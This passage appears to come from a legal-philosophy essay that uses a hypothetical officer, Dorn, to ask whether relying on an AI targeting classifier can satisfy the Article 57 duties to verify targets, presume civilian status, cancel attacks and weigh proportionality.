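Suppose evaluators have tested Dorn's classifier in towns like this one. Dorn has no trade register and no drone to send, and the enemy is shelling his unit from the compound. No further check is feasible, so he can meet the duty to verify by trusting the classifier. He could also meet every training requirement in the Political Declaration by learning the classifier's error rates and known weaknesses.

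If Dorn has time to have one input rechecked and picks the night traffic, he has made a check, and a court might well be satisfied. But the recommendation depends on the old database label, so a commander who makes reasonable use of the information available would pick that instead, and Dorn could do so only by luck.

The presumption in favour of civilian buildings is a harder case because it applies only if there is doubt. Dorn has none, since his screen shows only a score of 0.80. If his lack of doubt were a defence, an army could reduce its legal duties by showing its officers less information. The better reading is that the standard is that of a reasonably well-informed officer, so the army must let him see how old the label is. On that reading, the rule requires some understanding even though it doesn't mention it.

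Dorn may also fail to recognize when he has a duty to cancel. If someone tells him that the building is a bakery, he can see what that means without understanding the software. But he wouldn't reconsider on hearing of a ban on daytime driving, because he doesn't know that the recommendation is based partly on night traffic.

Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage differs from the other requirements because it is a moral judgment, so the reasons against deferring to a machine on moral questions apply to it. If an officer's screen shows only that the expected harm is "acceptable", whoever set the threshold for that label has done the weighing for her.

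Article 57 applies to all those who plan or decide on an attack, so it seems that one person need not know everything. An analyst could do Weir's work and pass the result to Dorn, who might then lawfully approve the strike because he has good reason to think someone competent has checked. Large staffs have to operate this way. But the analyst's knowledge must reach someone who can stop the strike, which apparently did not happen at Minab.
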